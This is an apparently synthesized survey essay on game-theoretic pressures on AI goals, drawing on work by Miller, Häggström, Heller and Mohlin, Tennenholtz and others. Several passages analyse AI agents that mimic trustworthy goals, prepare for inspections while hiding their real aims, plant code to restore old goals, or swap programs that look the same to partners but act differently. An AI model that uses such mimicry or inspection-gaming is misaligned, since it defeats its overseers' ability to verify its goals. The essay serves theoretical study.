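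If the attacker knows that the AI can lie, it learns nothing from the AI's claims, so it raids the fields. If the attacker knows that the AI can't lie, the AI will announce a strong castle whenever it has one, so the attacker infers from silence that the castle is weak and destroys it. Economists call this unravelling. An agent that can't lie often can't keep a secret either, because others take its silence as bad news.

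Suppose the AI loses 100 units of utility if it loses the castle and 20 if it is raided. The AI that can lie loses 20 every time. The honest AI loses nothing half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 50. Honesty is worse here whenever a raid is less than half as bad as losing the castle.

A reader's comment on Häggström (2020), in *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, suggests that the honest AI could use a random device that everyone can see to decide whether to stay silent when the castle is strong. Suppose it stays silent in half of those cases, and the attacker will do no more than raid if it thinks the castle has at least a one-in-three chance of being strong. A silent castle then has exactly that chance. The AI announces a strong castle a quarter of the time and loses nothing, and it is raided the rest of the time, for an average loss of 15, compared with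 the liar's 20. The honest AI is therefore hurt by its inability to commit to silence, and a goal that included keeping certain secrets might serve it better than either plain honesty or the freedom to lie.

### How much of a goal survives competition

How much an AI would change its goals depends on the number and relative power of the other agents around it. Miller and colleagues distinguish three environments. In the first, one AI is by far the most powerful agent, so how others treat it gives it no reason to change. In the second, the AI faces a few agents strong enough to matter, and will probably make some changes. In the third, which they call hyper-competitive, the AI lives among many comparable AIs and will die if it does slightly worse than they do. Miller and colleagues expect an AI in this third environment to give up almost all of its original goals.

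Suppose an AI's goals give a share p of their weight to influencing other agents, for example by being a good ally, and the remaining 1 − p to everything else it wants. Every day the AIs meet in random pairs and play a game in which they can rely on each other to cooperate only if their goals show that they will. An AI with a higher p gets more resources because, all else being equal, anyone choosing an ally would prefer one that gives 51% of its weight to not betraying friends over one that gives 50%.

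Suppose that every AI starts with a p of 0.5 and that those with the fewest resources die. An AI that moves to 0.51 is safer than the rest, so the others have to follow, and soon 0.51 is no longer enough. The same advantage exists at 0.6 and at 0.9, so p approaches 1. Even an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has reason to take each step, because an AI that survives with a slight interest in paperclips will make more of them than a dead one. AIs that refuse to change die, so selection would have the same effect even if no AI ever rewrote itself willingly.

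One of the three uses a fable to teach students the logic. A starving city asks Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, for help. He destroys the remaining food, then offers to free 70% of the residents from hunger, choosing those who mutilate themselves the most. Nearly everyone ends up either accepting death or stopping just short of it. The residents would do much better with a binding agreement to limit the harm, just as the AIs would do better if they could agree on a maximum p.

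The argument needs four assumptions:

- Many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- Being slightly less competitive than its neighbours kills an AI.
- All the AIs have the same technology.
- They don't coordinate to reduce the competition.

The second is demanding, since an AI with any reserves could keep some of its old goals. But the fourth looks weakest, because it fits badly with the rest of the argument. These AIs can read each other's goals and bind themselves by changing their own, which is what they would need to enforce a limit. They could, for example, all adopt a goal of refusing to deal with anyone whose p is above 0.5. Miller and colleagues accept that visible goals would make an agreement more stable, but reply that an AI might still break it in a way that only one neighbour could see, and so win that neighbour's favour. This could happen, but the neighbour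 would have to keep the secret, and the cheat would gain little unless it found many such neighbours.

A referee of the published version asked whether the argument defeats itself. If competition makes the AIs' goals more alike, they should find it easier to stop competing. That depends on what kind of goal they converge on. Two AIs that both want as many paperclips as possible have little reason to compete, but two that each want their own survival remain rivals even though they have the same kind of goal.

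Miller and colleagues also suggest that AIs under such pressure might converge on nearly the same goals. That requires one set of goals to be best whatever the others want. The $100 game is a counterexample, since demanding $80 pays only while fewer than 60% of agents do it. The same referee thought competition might make goals more varied or keep them changing forever. In response, Miller and colleagues stressed in the published version that convergence might not happen.

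### Changing goals more than once

An AI that changes its goals sensibly at every step can still reach an outcome that is disastrous by its original goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI wants only paperclips and expects to make 6. It allies with a thumbtack maximiser, and both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. The AI now expects the alliance to make 8 of each, which is an improvement by its original goal.

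Then a third party offers the allies a deal that would produce 20 thumbtacks and no paperclips. The AI judges the offer by its current goal. The alliance scores ½ × 8 + ½ × 8 = 8 and the deal scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 20 = 10, so the AI accepts. Measured by its original goal, its score has gone from 6 to 8 to 0, although it had good reasons for agreeing to each change at the time.

The outcome is worse in Miller and colleagues' own version, where the third party is a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless the allies adopt its goal. They agree because they expect the extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants as few paperclips as possible.

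The proposed safeguard is a clause that the AI adds when it first changes its goals, making it hate any later change that would leave it worse off, judged by its original goal. In the illustration, the AI would compare 0 paperclips with 8 and refuse the change. If it adds a similar clause every time it changes its goals, it will accept only changes that are improvements by all the goals it has ever had.

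The clause can block beneficial deals. Suppose the third party offers 7 paperclips and 15 thumbtacks instead. This deal scores 11 under the AI's current goal, and even under the original goal it is better than the 6 paperclips the AI expected at the start. But 7 is less than 8, so the clause rules it out. Each new clause rules out more deals. Miller and colleagues note that the original AI might want to limit its successors' freedom to add their own clauses, since these could stop them from doing what is best for paperclips.

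Partners also have reason to dislike the clause. The thumbtack maximiser joined the alliance to get more thumbtacks, and the deal for 20 would have given it 12 more than the alliance does. If it knows that such deals can be blocked because of its ally's old goal, it has less to gain from the alliance and may ask for better terms. Partners in general want the new goal to be hard to undo, and will trust it less if the old goal can still affect later decisions. The AI therefore probably can't both protect its original goal from later changes and give its partners full confidence in the new one.

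Partners may also suspect that the AI has secretly arranged to return to its old goal, for example by planting a virus that will restore it later. Once its goal had changed, the AI wouldn't want this and would spend resources searching for such a virus, since it couldn't be sure what it had done before the change. Both the search and the partners' suspicion make changing goals less worthwhile.

### Can any intelligence still have any goal?

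The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that this holds in any given environment, from a weak version, that more or less any such combination is possible in some environment. They reject only the strong version. A smarter AI will understand game theory better, so where other agents matter, its goals will come to depend partly on its intelligence. A brilliant AI that wants only paperclips might not survive among thousands of rivals, but it could if it were alone or far stronger than everyone else.

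One referee wasn't persuaded that intelligence would change the AI's goals and not merely its behaviour. That doubt applies mainly to cases like the buyer's, where partners care only about behaviour. Bostrom had also left some room for the argument by noting that minds able to modify themselves may face additional constraints, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Pressure from other agents could be another such constraint, and a more important one, because it could affect almost any goal.

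Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses "strong" and "weak" differently. Its weak thesis is that for any goal that is feasible to pursue, some possible agent pursues it. The strong thesis adds that such an agent needn't be especially complicated or inefficient. Both concern which minds could exist, not which would survive or stay the same among many other agents, so Miller and colleagues' argument leaves them largely untouched.

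The paper's argument also gives little reason to worry less about dangerous AI. Its abstract includes a sentence added at a referee's suggestion: "Nothing in our analysis weakens arguments concerning the risks of AGI." An AI that became dominant before it met any equals could keep its original goals. Even among equals, the referee argued, the goals that emerge from bargaining would include something for each major party. If people had built only a paperclip maximiser, its goal of making paperclips would be represented in the bargaining, but human interests would not. Even a small share of a very large future could mean an enormous number of paperclips.

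The pressure doesn't push goals towards morality either. Müller and Cannon, two critics of the standard argument for AI risk, suggest that a superintelligent AI able to reason about ethics would see that it shouldn't kill everyone for the sake of paperclips. Häggström replies that the AI would judge any new goal by how many paperclips it led to. The kidnapper's captive came to value ecosystems only because its kidnapper did, and a kidnapper that wanted paperclips could have converted a conservationist in the same way.

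Häggström concludes that AIs would rarely or never change their final goals, except in special game-theoretic situations. This sounds more cautious than the 2020 argument, which gives many reasons for an AI to change. The two are compatible, because a special kind of situation can still be common. For example, an AI that dealt every day with rivals able to read its goals would almost always be in such a situation.

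## The case that hidden goals escape the pressure

Most agents can't read each other's source code. They see what others do and say, and an agent can often do and say the right things without having the goal that usually produces them. Sceptics conclude that others can reward a goal only if they can tell it from an imitation. Otherwise, an agent gives something up by changing its goals and gets nothing in return.

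In the example of the two firms, an output bonus of 3 that firm 2 couldn't see cut firm 1's profit from 16 to 13.75.

Firm 2 might eventually learn that such bonuses are common, even if it can't tell which firms have them. Suppose that many firms meet in random pairs, that a share s of them have the bonus, and that everyone knows s. Average output is then 4 + s. An ordinary firm responds by producing 4 − s/2, and a firm with the bonus produces 5.5 − s/2. Their average profits are

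ordinary firm: (4 − s/2)²

firm with the bonus: (5.5 − s/2)(2.5 − s/2)

The ordinary firm earns 2.25 more, whatever s is. Ordinary firms cut their output as the bonus spreads, but this gives every firm they meet the same benefit, and only the firms with the bonus lose money by producing too much.

Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, made the general point that if agents with different preferences face the same mix of behaviour from others, the one that acts most like a maximiser of material payoff will earn the most. Samuelson considered this the main difficulty with the indirect evolutionary approach, whose results depend on agents being able to see each other's preferences.

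### Goals that nobody can see

*Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (Ely and Yilankaya, 1997) shows that the population's overall pattern of play must then be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. In the buyer's game, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

With weak further assumptions, play must also be a perfect equilibrium, which roughly means one that survives occasional mistakes. In the ultimatum game, for example, suppose proposers can't recognise the responders who refuse an offer of 2 out of 10. A proposer who offers 5 keeps 5, and one who offers 2 keeps 8 if the responder accepts, so offering 2 is better as long as refusers make up less than three eighths of the population. Refusers then get nothing as responders, while opportunists, who accept the offer, get 2, and the refusers die out. If there are more refusers than that, proposers offer everyone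 5 and both types earn the same. But whenever a proposer offers 2 by mistake, a refuser loses the 2 that an opportunist would have taken, so the refusers' share slowly shrinks until offering 2 becomes better again.

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion about the preferences themselves. In their model, a society splits into subgroups whose members interact. Individualistic preferences aim directly at one's own material payoff. When nobody can see anyone's preferences, individualistic ones are locally stable in essentially any standard environment, meaning that they recover from small disturbances. In many environments they are also globally stable, so the population returns to them after much larger disturbances. Both results require a large number of subgroups. Small populations can behave differently, because an agent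 can gain an advantage by harming its rivals.

Ely and Yilankaya's result limits agents' behaviour more than their goals. A buyer that wants money and a buyer that wants suppliers to suffer will both break confidences in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They earn the same, so selection doesn't favour either. Hidden goals can therefore escape the pressure in two ways. Partners don't reward the useful ones, and selection doesn't remove odd ones that never affect what an agent does.

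### Between full visibility and none

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) covers the whole range from fully visible preferences to fully hidden ones. In its model, individuals meet at random and play a two-person game, and they can have any preferences over its outcomes. Each player sees its opponent's preferences with probability p, and otherwise knows only how common each preference type is. One player may see the other's preferences while the other does not see theirs. The newcomers in the stability test all have the same preferences.

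When p is 1, a stable outcome must be efficient, as Tu and Juang also found. An efficient outcome here gives the highest material payoff that two players can get by playing the same way, which in the buyer's game is 3 each from mutual cooperation. When p is 0, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. Every strict equilibrium, where a player who switched alone would do worse, is also stable. Mutual defection is strict because a buyer that cooperated with a defector would get 0 instead of 1.

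Both conclusions largely hold for outcomes in which no one randomises when p is close to 1 or close to 0. The one exception is that an inefficient strict equilibrium may stop being stable as soon as p rises above zero. This favours the view that visible goals matter.

The secret handshake in the buyer's game is an example. The newcomers still earn as much from the resident defectors as the residents do. If they recognise each other only with probability p, they earn from one another on average

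3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

The first term covers meetings in which both newcomers recognise each other, the second those in which only one does, and the third those in which neither does. With p at 0.1, the average is 1.29. One-sided recognition also raises the average, because a newcomer that cooperates with a defecting newcomer loses 1 but gives its partner an extra 4. The newcomers therefore spread even though each newcomer recognises another only one time in ten.

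This works only if recognition, when it happens, is certain. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if the signal of another player's goals is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable, however often players receive it. Suppose that newcomers are 1% of the population, and that 60% of newcomers and 40% of residents show some sign. About 98.5% of the agents with the sign are then residents, so newcomers that cooperated on seeing it would nearly always be cooperating with a defector. Observing an agent's actual goals occasionally can therefore have more effect than always receiving a weak signal of them.

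### Mimics

Dekel and colleagues treat p as fixed, so the agents in their model can't do anything to hide their goals. In practice, an agent could gain a great deal as a mimic, showing the signs of a rewarded goal without having it. For example, if people trust those who blush when they lie, someone who usually blushes but can suppress it at the crucial moment would do better than someone who always blushes when lying.

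Samuelson argued that whenever a population has settled on preferences that differ from material payoff, an individual gains by imitating those preferences while keeping material ones. Once signals can evolve too, he said, "all bets are off." Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, made the same objection to the idea that tightened lips or a flash of the eyes give feelings away. These signals and their link to feelings also evolved. "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible," they wrote, since animals and people mislead one another all the time.

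How good must detection be to keep mimics out? Take a population made up almost wholly of conditional cooperators, who earn 3 from each other. A mimic enters and always defects. With probability d its partner detects it and defects too, so the mimic gets 1. Otherwise the partner cooperates and the mimic gets 5. Its average is

d × 1 + (1 − d) × 5 = 5 − 4d

This is less than 3 only if d is above one half. In general, let T be the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection. Imitation fails if dP + (1 − d)T < R, which gives

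d > (T − R) / (T − P)

The threshold rises with the reward for betrayal. Partners would have to detect 75% of mimics if exploiting a cooperator brought 9 instead of 5, and 96% if it brought 50. A supplier may therefore be able to screen buyers well enough to share an ordinary design, but not its most valuable one.

False alarms also raise the share of mimics that partners must detect. If conditional cooperators mistake each other for mimics 20% of the time, and defect when they do, they earn an average of only 2.76 from each other, and the required detection rate rises from 50% to 56%.

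The calculation also assumes that mimics are rare. With d at 0.75, conditional cooperators that trust everyone they haven't caught earn more than mimics only if mimics make up less than 80% of the population. Above that share, the cooperators lose too much to the mimics they miss. Detection this accurate can protect existing cooperation, but it can't establish cooperation in a population made up almost entirely of mimics.

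The secret handshake has the same weakness. Wiseman and Yilankaya (2001), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, find that newcomers whose handshake is a costly signal can take over from defectors, but a second wave can then invade by imitating the signal. The paper also shows that cooperation still occurs a positive fraction of the time, even as new types become extremely rare.

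### When the ability to deceive evolves as well

Robson and Samuelson wanted a single model in which preferences, signals and reactions to signals all evolve. Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019) takes a step in that direction. Each individual in the model has both a preference and a level of cognitive sophistication. The lowest level does not reduce material payoff, and each higher level reduces it more. When individuals of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one may deceive the other.

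In the model, a successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The deceiver also knows whether the attempt worked. If it failed, or if both players have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium given those preferences.

Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the smallest value of k/q over all the higher levels, where k is the cost of a level and q is the probability that someone at that level deceives an opponent at the lowest one. In most games in which players can punish one another, they find that an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating alone is no greater than this cost. In the buyer's game the gain is 5 − 3 = 2. If a level that costs 0.5 lets a player deceive a quarter of their partners, and no other level has a lower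 k/q, the effective cost is 2 and cooperation just survives. If the same level lets a player deceive 40% of their partners, the effective cost is 1.25. A deceiver then gains 0.8 on average at a cost of 0.5, so deceivers spread.

This is a harder test than the threshold of one half, because a deceiver that fails can still cooperate and get 3, whereas the mimic in the earlier calculation got only 1 when its partner detected it. Detection alone therefore can't protect cooperation in Heller and Mohlin's model. If deception didn't itself lower an agent's payoff, the agent would gain from trying it even if it succeeded only once in a thousand attempts.

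Even when deception takes little effort and always works against less sophisticated opponents, only efficient outcomes can be stable in most games, because individuals at the same level of sophistication still see each other's preferences. If the efficient outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, as when two firms both gain from using the same technical standard, it is stable no matter how much effort deception takes. In such a stable state, everyone has the lowest level of sophistication, because a talent for deception gives no advantage when everyone plays the same action anyway.

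In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when the ability to deceive reduces a deceiver's payoff too little for cooperation to last, no outcome is stable. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population then cycles endlessly between periods when almost everyone is naive and cooperative and periods when individuals of different sophistication coexist and play inefficiently. Some games can also settle into a very wasteful state. In their version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, nearly everyone may give up 1 unit of payoff for the ability to deceive, even though almost nobody is left to deceive.

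Heller and Mohlin then let players who aren't deceived see each other's preferences only with probability p. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation now fails for any p below 1, however large the payoff penalty for deception. The earlier threshold of one half was calculated only for a mimic that always defects. Suppose the residents will cooperate with anyone they expect to defect no more than 10% of the time. Newcomers that defect exactly that often earn 3.2 from residents, compared with the residents' 3, even if everyone sees what they are. Residents could stop them by refusing to cooperate with anyone who might defect at all, but this works only if residents can always recognise one another. Otherwise, they will sometimes defect against a fellow resident because it might be a newcomer.

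### How much visibility is enough

These results weaken the case for visible goals less than they seem to. They show that cooperation can't be permanently safe from every possible newcomer, but it could still be common most of the time. The result for partial visibility also assumes that preferences concern only what players do. A 2009 model by Herold and Kuzmics, which Heller and Mohlin extend, lets preferences depend on the partner's type as well. A wide range of outcomes, including mutual cooperation, can then be stable when visibility is almost perfect. For example, a buyer might value cooperation with trustworthy suppliers in particular, and refuse a newcomer because of its type even if it defects only 10% of the time.

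Where actions vary continuously, partial visibility is enough to create some pressure. Suppose firm 2 sees firm 1's bonus with probability p and otherwise produces 4. Firm 1 doesn't know whether firm 2 has seen it. If the bonus raises firm 1's output by x, firm 2 cuts its own by px/2 on average, and firm 1's profit becomes

(4 + x)(4 − (1 − p/2)x) = 16 + 2px − (1 − p/2)x²

For any p above zero, a small enough x raises profit, but by at most p²/(1 − p/2). This maximum is 2 when firm 2 always sees the bonus, 0.33 when it sees the bonus half the time, and about 0.01 when it sees it one time in ten. The original bonus of 3 raises profit only if p is above about 0.61. Firms therefore still have a reason to change their goals slightly when visibility is poor, but that reason soon becomes too weak to matter as visibility falls.

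In a few models, non-selfish preferences can persist even when other agents cannot see them. Samuelson's argument assumes that every type of agent faces the same behaviour from others, which is not true if agents tend to meet others of their own type. Alger and Weibull (2013) find in *Homo Moralis* that a mixture of selfishness and morality is then stable even though preferences are private. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) identifies a class of non-selfish preferences that keeps its advantage when preferences are hidden but agents choose their partners.

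Mistaken beliefs can also protect hidden altruists. *On the Evolution of Preferences* (Gamba, 2011) uses a short Centipede Game, in which two players take turns to end the game or pass. Selfish players expect others to end it early, so they end it themselves and never discover that altruists would have passed. If a share q of the population is altruistic, altruists earn 3q on average and selfish players earn 0.5 + q, so altruists do better once they make up more than a quarter of the population. This advantage lasts only while the selfish players never experiment. A capable AI could test its beliefs about others, so it seems unlikely to stay mistaken in this way.

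Agents may also choose to make themselves readable to others. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010) shows that if conversation reveals the players' strategies with certainty, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone, including cooperation in a game played only once.

Suppose a buyer can pay for an inspection that reliably reveals its goals, and suppliers share designs only with buyers that pass. A conditional cooperator gets 3 minus the price of the inspection, compared with 1 if its goals stay hidden, so it will pay any price below 2. A self-interested buyer would fail the inspection, so it gains nothing by paying unless it first becomes a conditional cooperator. This gives it a reason to change its goals, so the original pressure returns.

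The sceptic's best answer is that a buyer that only mimics the goals the supplier wants will prepare for the inspection. Passing it shows how the buyer behaves while being inspected, but the supplier needs to know which goals will guide the buyer once it has the design. The goals of present AI systems are at best partly visible, so a supplier can't count on an inspection to reveal this. Making its goals legible also helps an agent only if it can't control what others see.

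### Pressure on appearances

When partners can't easily see an agent's goals, they reward the signs they take as evidence of those goals. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* observes that people who are free to choose their partners have a reason to advertise how cooperative they are, to read other people's minds, and to manipulate them.

Training can push an AI in this direction even if the AI never plans to deceive. If suppliers share designs with buyers that write considerate messages, training on completed deals will reinforce considerate messages. These messages may come from real concern for suppliers, but a habit of writing them would earn the same reward. Selection among competing systems has the same limitation, since customers can prefer only the differences they notice.

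Signs are more informative when they are expensive to fake. Suppose imitation costs a mimic k per deal, perhaps because it has to keep up a consistent story or pass up small chances to cheat, while a real conditional cooperator shows the same signs at no extra cost. The mimic now averages 5 − 4d − k, so imitation fails if

4d + k > 2

Partners that detect only 30% of mimics can still keep them out if faking lowers a mimic's payoff by more than 0.8. If partners detect none, faking has to lower it by more than 2, which is the full amount a mimic gains by betraying a cooperator. A self-interested buyer that wants the design does best to look trustworthy and keep its goals, unless faking lowers its payoff by more than these amounts. It would then do better to become a conditional cooperator, because it would lose more by faking than it would gain from betrayal.

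## The case for committing without changing goals

If partners want only reliable conduct, as the supplier does, an agent can provide it while its final goals stay as they are.

Businesses have long used contracts, deposits and money held by a third party to commit themselves without changing their goals. If the buyer puts up a bond of 3, which it forfeits if it leaks the design, the bond works like a court's fine of 3, and even a buyer that cares only about costs keeps the secret. The bond also works on a buyer that posts it only to look trustworthy, because that buyer would forfeit as much for a leak as an honest one.

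A bond covers only harms that someone can detect. If leaks are detected with probability r, leaking brings the buyer 5 − 3r on average, and the bond deters it only if r is above two thirds. A larger bond would help if the buyer could afford it, but no bond covers harms that nobody thought to list or that nobody could prove. A supplier would still be safer from those harms with a buyer that wished it well.

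An agent can also commit to a rule of conduct. In the game of splitting $100, rigid demands for $80 left everyone worse off. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation, describes a more careful commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other side refuses a stated split. Two agents that both name an even split get $50 each. Unlike the agenda's proposal to give an agent a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what its owner values, this rule does not change the agent's goals. But it is brittle, because if one agent insists on an even split and the other on 60–40 in its own favour, both get nothing.

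### Programs that read one another

Software agents may be able to bind themselves without a court. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. One program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If the buyer and the supplier both submit it, the texts match and each gets 3. A player that switches programs faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The pair is a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Both players still want only their own material payoff.

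The same device works in other games. Each program contains an action for every player and a punishment for anyone whose program differs. Tennenholtz proves that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could get while the others punished it. Some of these outcomes are lopsided. If the programs make the supplier always share the design and the buyer leak it half the time, the buyer gets 4 and the supplier gets 1.5. The supplier accepts this because any other program would get it at most 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. So programs can enforce an agreement without determining which one the players reach.

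Comparing texts is fragile. Adding a comment to one copy of the program is enough to make the other defect, as Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead uses programs that search for a proof of what the other program will do. A simple one cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it, because if the proof is sound, the opponent will cooperate.

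Two of these programs will cooperate with each other if they search through long enough proofs, even though each is waiting for a proof about the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which holds that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it has a proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By the theorem, the proof therefore exists.

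Programs can also run one another instead of looking for proofs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) favour this approach in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* because such programs respond the same way to any two opponents that act alike. The programs need some way to stop, since two that simply simulate each other will run for ever.

All these methods assume that the code a partner reads is the code that determines what happens. In an example from the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda, two robots play by pressing buttons, and one robot's program may output "cooperate" while its arm presses the other button. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove a general result about this problem. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but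 acts differently, the only stable outcomes in which nobody randomises are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. An agent that partners have tested only on certain inputs can make such a swap, because it can behave differently on all the others.

Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments in which eight programs received signals that partly revealed their opponent's identity. Each program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing a program it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs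 and signals, but a supplier that relies on code evidently still has to see much of it.

### Keeping promises by deciding differently

A referee of Miller and colleagues' paper suggested that an agent might not need new goals if it made decisions differently. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend one such alternative in *Functional Decision Theory*. Under causal decision theory, a standard view, an agent should choose the act that will cause the best results from now on. Under functional decision theory, it should choose the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome, counting the effects on anyone who predicts that output.

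The two theories disagree about a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit devised. An agent is dying in the desert, which is as bad for it as losing $1,000,000. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers it a ride to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival, but can't enforce the payment. Once in the city, a causal agent has nothing to gain by paying. It already knows this in the desert, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves it there. Its average loss is $990,000. A functional agent with exactly the same goals pays, because the driver would probably have left it in the desert if its decision procedure refused to pay. It loses $10,990 on average, mostly because the driver wrongly disbelieves it one time in a hundred.

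The buyer could apply the same reasoning to suppliers. Suppose a supplier predicts the buyer's decision correctly with probability q, and shares the design only if it predicts that the buyer will keep it confidential. A buyer that keeps confidences averages 3q + (1 − q), and one that breaks them averages 5(1 − q) + q, so keeping them is better only if q is above two thirds. A functional buyer therefore keeps the confidences of suppliers that predict it this well and betrays the rest, so it offers less assurance than a buyer that cares about suppliers for their own sake.

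Critics object that paying the driver is pointless once the agent is safe. Some causal decision theorists accept that it is rational to bind oneself beforehand to an act that would be irrational without the binding. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who act as they would have bound themselves to act get more of what they want, without having to arrange the binding. But they admit they have no satisfactory account of how an agent should reason about what would happen if its decision procedure produced a different output from the one it actually produces.

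The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a causal agent that expects to face such cases has reason to rewrite the way it decides. This self-modification changes how the agent pursues its goals, not what they are, so the argument for protecting final goals gives the agent no reason to refuse it.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated selection among ways of deciding while keeping the payoffs fixed. The 10,000 agents met in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a signal of the other's type. Some always cooperated, and some always defected, as causal agents do in this game. Functional agents cooperated only when they expected to gain by it, which required a partner that appeared to be another functional agent. When the signals were 60% accurate or worse, functional agents never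 cooperated and did no better than defectors. When accuracy was about 65% or higher, they took over the population. However, defectors in the simulation couldn't learn to send the functional agents' signal. If they could, partners would again face the problem of mimics, which would fake a way of deciding instead of a goal.

### When agents can ignore one another's goals

If agents can commit directly to an action, the economists' results on altruism and spite need to be re-examined. In the standard models, players always settle on an equilibrium of their subjective preferences, so each adjusts to what the other wants. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton point out in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that this leaves players open to exploitation. Their model allows some agents to fix an action regardless of the other side's preferences.

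Their main example is the general form of the two-firm game. A player that chooses a, against an opponent that chooses a′, earns

a(m + κa′ − a)

Each player's action helps the other when κ is positive and harms the other when κ is negative. The two firms with identical products have m = 12 and κ = −1, for which the standard models select the spiteful weight of −1/3.

Spite raises a firm's profit only if the other firm responds by producing less. Against an ordinary firm, a firm that puts a weight of −1/3 on its rival's profit produces 4.8. The ordinary firm cuts its output to 3.6, and the spiteful firm earns 17.28, compared with the 16 it would earn without spite. If the other firm produces 4 regardless, the spiteful firm produces about 4.67 and earns only 15.56.

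DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in a class of games that includes this one, always playing the ordinary equilibrium action is now weakly stable, meaning that newcomers can match the residents' earnings but can't beat them. The spiteful weight is also only weakly stable, because two firms with that weight each produce 4.5, and a newcomer that always produces 4.5 earns as much against them. No strategy is stable enough to drive out all newcomers. In the standard models, selection leads only to spite in this game, but here it may equally lead to plain profit-seeking behaviour.

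Working out a response to each opponent takes more computation than doing the same thing every time. If that computation reduces a firm's payoff even slightly, firms that always produce 4.5 earn more than the spiteful firms they copy, instead of tying with them. But firms that always produce 4.5 can't last either, because a newcomer can earn more (14.06) by producing 3.75 against them. The only stable strategy left is to produce 4 every time, so selection no longer favors spite.

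The same costs can stop newcomers from using the secret handshake to invade a population of defectors. Without these costs, the handshake works however few newcomers there are. If recognising each other lowers the newcomers' payoff by 0.1 in the buyer's game, they earn more than the defectors only when they make up more than 5% of the population.

The result changes again when agents play several games. An agent that relies on fixed actions may need a separate action for each game, while an agent with preferences can apply the same weight to all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents that divided their time between two versions of the game. The simulation subtracted 0.00001 from an agent's payoff for the ability to work out responses, and 0.001 or 0.002 for each separate action or weight the agent carried.

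Altruism and spite then returned. When one game was almost neutral, the population became altruistic if the agents strongly helped each other in the other game, and spiteful if they strongly harmed each other. An even mix of games with κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5 produced altruism. When most games had κ = 0.05, the population became spiteful even if only about a tenth of the games had κ = −0.75. If both games were nearly neutral, the agents cared little about each other's payoffs, and in one case they used a single fixed action for both games.

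These results depend on the size of the costs. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the cost of each extra action or weight just high enough for preferences to win. They concede that it may look unrealistically large, at 100 to 200 times the cost of reasoning, though it is still less than 1% of what an agent earns in a nearly neutral game. They suggest that AI agents trained together might similarly develop preferences about each other, because training often favours simple policies. A buyer that makes one kind of deal may therefore need only a contract, but if its deals keep changing, a general concern for its partners could be a simpler commitment than a new rule for each deal.

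### An AI that can only cooperate

People could also commit themselves by choosing an AI that can't defect. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) studies what happens to the users of such an AI. In its model, users meet in random pairs and send AI agents to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. With the payoffs of the buyer's game, mutual cooperation gives each user 3. Selfish users value it at 3, but conditional cooperators get a bonus of 3 from it, so they value it at 6. Users can't see each other's preferences. Each user chooses either a constrained AI, which can only cooperate, or a free one, which does what the user prefers. Both sides see which AI the other has chosen before they act.

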